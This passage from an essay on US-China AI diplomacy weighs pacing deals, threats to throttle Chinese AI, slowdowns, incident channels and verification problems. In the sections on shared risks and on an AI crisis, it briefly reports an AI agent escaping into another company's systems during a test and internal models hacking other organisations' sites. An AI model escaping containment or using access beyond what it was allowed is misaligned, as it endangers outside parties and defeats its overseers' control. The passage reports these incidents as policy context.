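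The 1960s are also evidence against McGuire's plan, since the Soviet Union responded to American superiority by building missiles as fast as it could. McGuire could reply that the United States can restrict China's supply of chips, while it could never restrict Soviet missile factories. The START negotiations, in which a declining Soviet Union made most of the concessions, fit his argument better.

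Chinese officials know that history too. McGuire himself reports that leading Chinese military strategists partly blame arms control concessions for Soviet decline. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official for AI, recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing how Washington and Moscow had slowly built up nuclear coordination. "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," the counterpart answered. A government that draws this lesson may withstand heavy pressure before it signs anything.

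A wider gap would not make Chinese AI safe either. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* argues that China will develop advanced AI even if it stays behind, so it recommends competing and cooperating at the same time. Under McGuire's plan, a serious agreement would come only after the controls had worked for some time, and Chinese models would keep improving in the meantime.

### Threatening to throttle China's AI

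The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib similarly argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not accept a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. They say Washington must therefore be ready to threaten "throttling" to bring about a mutual deal. Tighter limits on chips and on the use of foreign data centres would be obvious ways to throttle China.

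Their aim differs from McGuire's, because a mutual deal would have to offer China more than permanent second place. A year earlier, Goldstein and Salib (2025) had argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that Chinese progress made collaboration the rational choice for the United States. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, they suggested that the two governments jointly back one leading laboratory, which would be one way to share the gains from AI.

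A threat can change the bargain even if no one carries it out. Suppose, in the example, that China expects a share of 50 from the race, the race carries a 20 per cent risk, and Washington offers China 35. China refuses, since racing is worth 40. If throttling would cut China's expected share to 40, racing would be worth only 32, and China should accept the offer.

Past attempts at economic and military pressure had mixed results. China made its 2015 promise on commercial hacking just after the United States threatened sanctions, and Nixon traded away most of the Safeguard missile defence for limits on Soviet forces. But Congress's attempt to tie Soviet trade to emigration backfired. Nixon could give up Safeguard in negotiations, whereas Congress had written its demand into law, so Moscow could meet it only by publicly conceding on how it treated its own citizens. Goldstein and Salib's proposed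 threat is more likely to work if Washington makes it privately and can credibly withdraw it.

That may be difficult now that the American rule on foreign data centres has taken effect. Washington gains little by threatening to impose a rule already in force, though it could offer to relax it. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, Rhodium Group compares negotiating technology controls with China to enforcing them strictly, and thinks a path between the two is more likely than either. Beijing would then find it hard to know whether Washington would relax the controls in exchange for concessions.

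Many Americans think the United States should not trade chips for Chinese safety commitments, and Singer wants Washington to reject any such exchange. Singer's objection, like Sheehan's similar one, is weaker against a pacing agreement that limits large data centres, because outsiders can observe them. Washington could also release chips in stages as China complied, but China would keep the chips already delivered if the agreement failed.

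### Slowdown as containment

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI voiced similar views. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) collected reactions for the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, thought that a leader whose lead is shrinking naturally wants everyone else to slow down, and predicted that no American company would do so. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming edge.

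The newspaper is hardly a neutral source, but the suspicion has some basis. Amodei also urged Washington to tighten controls on chips and to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models. Lifland and colleagues favour slowing American laboratories even without an agreement. They argue that this would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to copy and less to steal. The argument is meant to reassure Americans, but a Chinese reader could easily take it as confirming the suspicion.

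In *MAD problem* (2026), Tong Zhao, the Carnegie analyst who proposed the combined missile limit, says Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior country. Part of this distrust dates from the "unequal treaties" China signed with foreign powers in the nineteenth century. Chinese officials are wary of any deal that could lock the country into second-tier status.

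Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg have the opposite worry. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), they argue that China wants AI arms control because it is behind and intends to cheat, and that American courts and companies would enforce the rules at home while the Communist Party ignored them in China. A freeze would keep America ahead if both countries obeyed it, but would let China overtake if only America did. Inspection could therefore ease the American fear of cheating, but not the Chinese fear, which is of the terms themselves.

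A slowdown by American companies alone probably would not contain China for long, since it would give Chinese laboratories time to catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) distinguishes the calendar lag, which is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, from the catch-up time, which is how long the leader could halt and still be ahead. If Chinese laboratories trail by eight months but could close that gap in four, America can pause for only four. Hal Brands similarly argues in AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) that an American slowdown needs Chinese restraint in return.

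### Talks on shared risks

Some Chinese scholars favour agreements that would not limit the AI race. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, recommends starting with misuse by criminals and terrorists. The two governments could name critical infrastructure that neither should attack with AI and draw up voluntary lists of unacceptable cyber activities. For failures of advanced models, Xiao suggests a joint technical group and emergency contacts in each government, because an accident could look like an attack. To show why foreign help matters, Xiao cites an OpenAI agent that escaped into Hugging Face's systems during a test and was contained partly with an open model from China's Z.ai.

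Xiao, who works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also criticises the Chinese government for not publishing a clear agenda. In September, a few weeks after the article appeared, the two governments agreed on an incident channel, which is close to what Xiao proposed.

Beall proposes something similar from the American side and calls it a "competition floor". The United States would compete without restraint and tighten its export controls above the floor, while the two countries would coordinate on AI weapons and runaway AI below it. Xiao, by contrast, asks both governments to avoid new sanctions and technology restrictions just before talks. The November rule on data centres was closer to Beall's approach, and it did not prevent the Shenzhen meeting.

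The 1971 accident agreement supports this kind of proposal better than any other case, because the two sides did not have to settle who was stronger. McGuire objects that China used the 2024 talks to complain about chips and would do so again. It might, but in 1970 Kissinger kept the technical part of Moscow's proposal on accidental war and left out the part aimed at China. A more serious criticism is that such agreements do nothing to slow a dangerous race. Xiao does not claim they would, and presents the dialogue as a way to manage competition.

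Xiao thinks technical cooperation needs a minimum of political confidence first. A Hoover Institution paper calls for the reverse, a new détente based on AI arms control. The Soviet case partly supports both views, since a wish for better relations helped produce the agreements, which then became part of détente.

### Promises that may not last

A bargain that suits both sides now can fail if one of them expects to grow stronger. The political scientist James Fearon explained why in "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995). Because both sides suffer losses in a war, there should usually be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. But a rising power cannot commit itself to keeping those terms once it is stronger, so its rival may prefer to fight while it still has the advantage.

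In the invented example, suppose that the two countries freeze at 70 to 30, the result both expect from a race. Two years later, Chinese researchers find methods that get much more from the same chips, and both governments expect a renewed race to end 50 to 50. Racing is worth 40 to China and the freeze only 30, so China leaves or demands new terms. An American government that foresaw this would have less reason to sign.

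Washington and Moscow dealt with the problem partly by limiting the 1972 missile freeze to five years, long enough to negotiate a replacement. In AI, where a lead can shrink within weeks, the terms might need review every few months. The two governments also observed SALT II's main limits for years, although the treaty never entered into force. Governments that distrust each other can therefore keep an agreement when breaking it would start a race that neither wants.

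The design of an agreement can also make it more stable. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests asking which version would least increase the chance of winning for the first country to break it. A rule that leaves huge data centres idle does badly by this test, because a cheater could restart them in a day. A limit on the number of chips would take longer to undo. The paper adds that an agreement is more stable the more it reduces the danger of catastrophe, since a country that leaves brings that danger back.

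### Inspection

Each government can trust a limit only if it can see whether the other is keeping it. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in "Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (2020) that rivals seldom limit their weapons mainly because inspection that reveals enough to prove compliance often also reveals enough to help the other side attack.

The argument fits the Cold War well. Moscow feared that a halt in producing weapons material would expose its small stockpile. The 1972 agreements limited launchers, which satellites could count, but did not limit warheads.

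Inspectors checking an AI agreement might count chips or measure a data centre's electricity use without learning much about the models inside. But to check whether a laboratory had found a better training method, they would need to see its most valuable secrets. *MAD problem* reports that some in China already suspect that requests for safety data are a ruse to take Chinese technology, and American companies likewise fear Chinese theft. A list of data centres would also help anyone planning to sabotage them.

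Dodge and Hochberg think verification is close to impossible because the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign with no change that an inspector could see. They add that chip smuggling shows how badly governments enforce even the rules on physical goods. By their own account, Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument. Instead of a treaty, they want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, the machines that make them, cloud services and skilled people. They think these advantages could last five to ten years.

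Dodge and Hochberg's historical examples are Germany's breaches of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet violations of arms control. American doubts about Moscow's 1964 promise on plutonium reactors lend their argument some support. But the record is more mixed than they suggest, since Moscow also accepted the INF Treaty, which required it to give up far more missiles than the United States had to.

Smuggling also counts against the export controls that Dodge and Hochberg favour. If governments cannot track chips well enough for a treaty, they will struggle to keep them out of China. Dodge and Hochberg can reasonably answer that export controls still slow a rival when some chips get through, while a treaty that only one side obeys is worse than none. This is convincing for a limit on models or research, which a country could break in secret, but less so for a limit on very large data centres,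 because an occasional hidden shipment would not supply enough chips for significant cheating. If the American advantages do run out within ten years, Washington could face an equal China without any agreement.

### An AI crisis as a spur

Besides pressure and concessions, McGuire considers waiting for the AI equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis. He credits that crisis with the first US–Soviet nuclear agreements, and points out that Chinese leaders have never been through such an event. He rejects waiting because it means gambling on a disaster, though others expect a disaster to happen. josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, thinks that neither country can usefully slow down alone and describes how the two might slow down together after a "warning shot".

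In the example, a crisis that raised both governments' estimate of the risk from 10 to 20 per cent would make a bargain possible. If it raised only Washington's estimate, the two sides would still fall just short of a bargain. In 1962 Kennedy and Khrushchev faced the same danger during the same two weeks and knew what had caused it. An AI accident could be far more ambiguous, and each government might blame the other or conclude that it needed better AI of its own.

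The AI incidents of 2026 have not had the effect that the Cuban missile crisis had. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July that internal models had hacked other organisations' sites. The two companies paused training on new models, strengthened their safeguards and then largely resumed. That autumn the United States and China agreed on an incident channel but not on any limits. Limits would probably require a much worse event, and even the Cuban crisis did not lead to limits on missiles.

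The Cuban crisis also led quickly to a test ban partly because the negotiators already had a text for one. Pacing AI has no such text yet. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, writes that no one knows what pacing would mean or how to carry it out, and warns that unless this is worked out first, governments will adopt a flawed version when the speed of AI begins to frighten them.
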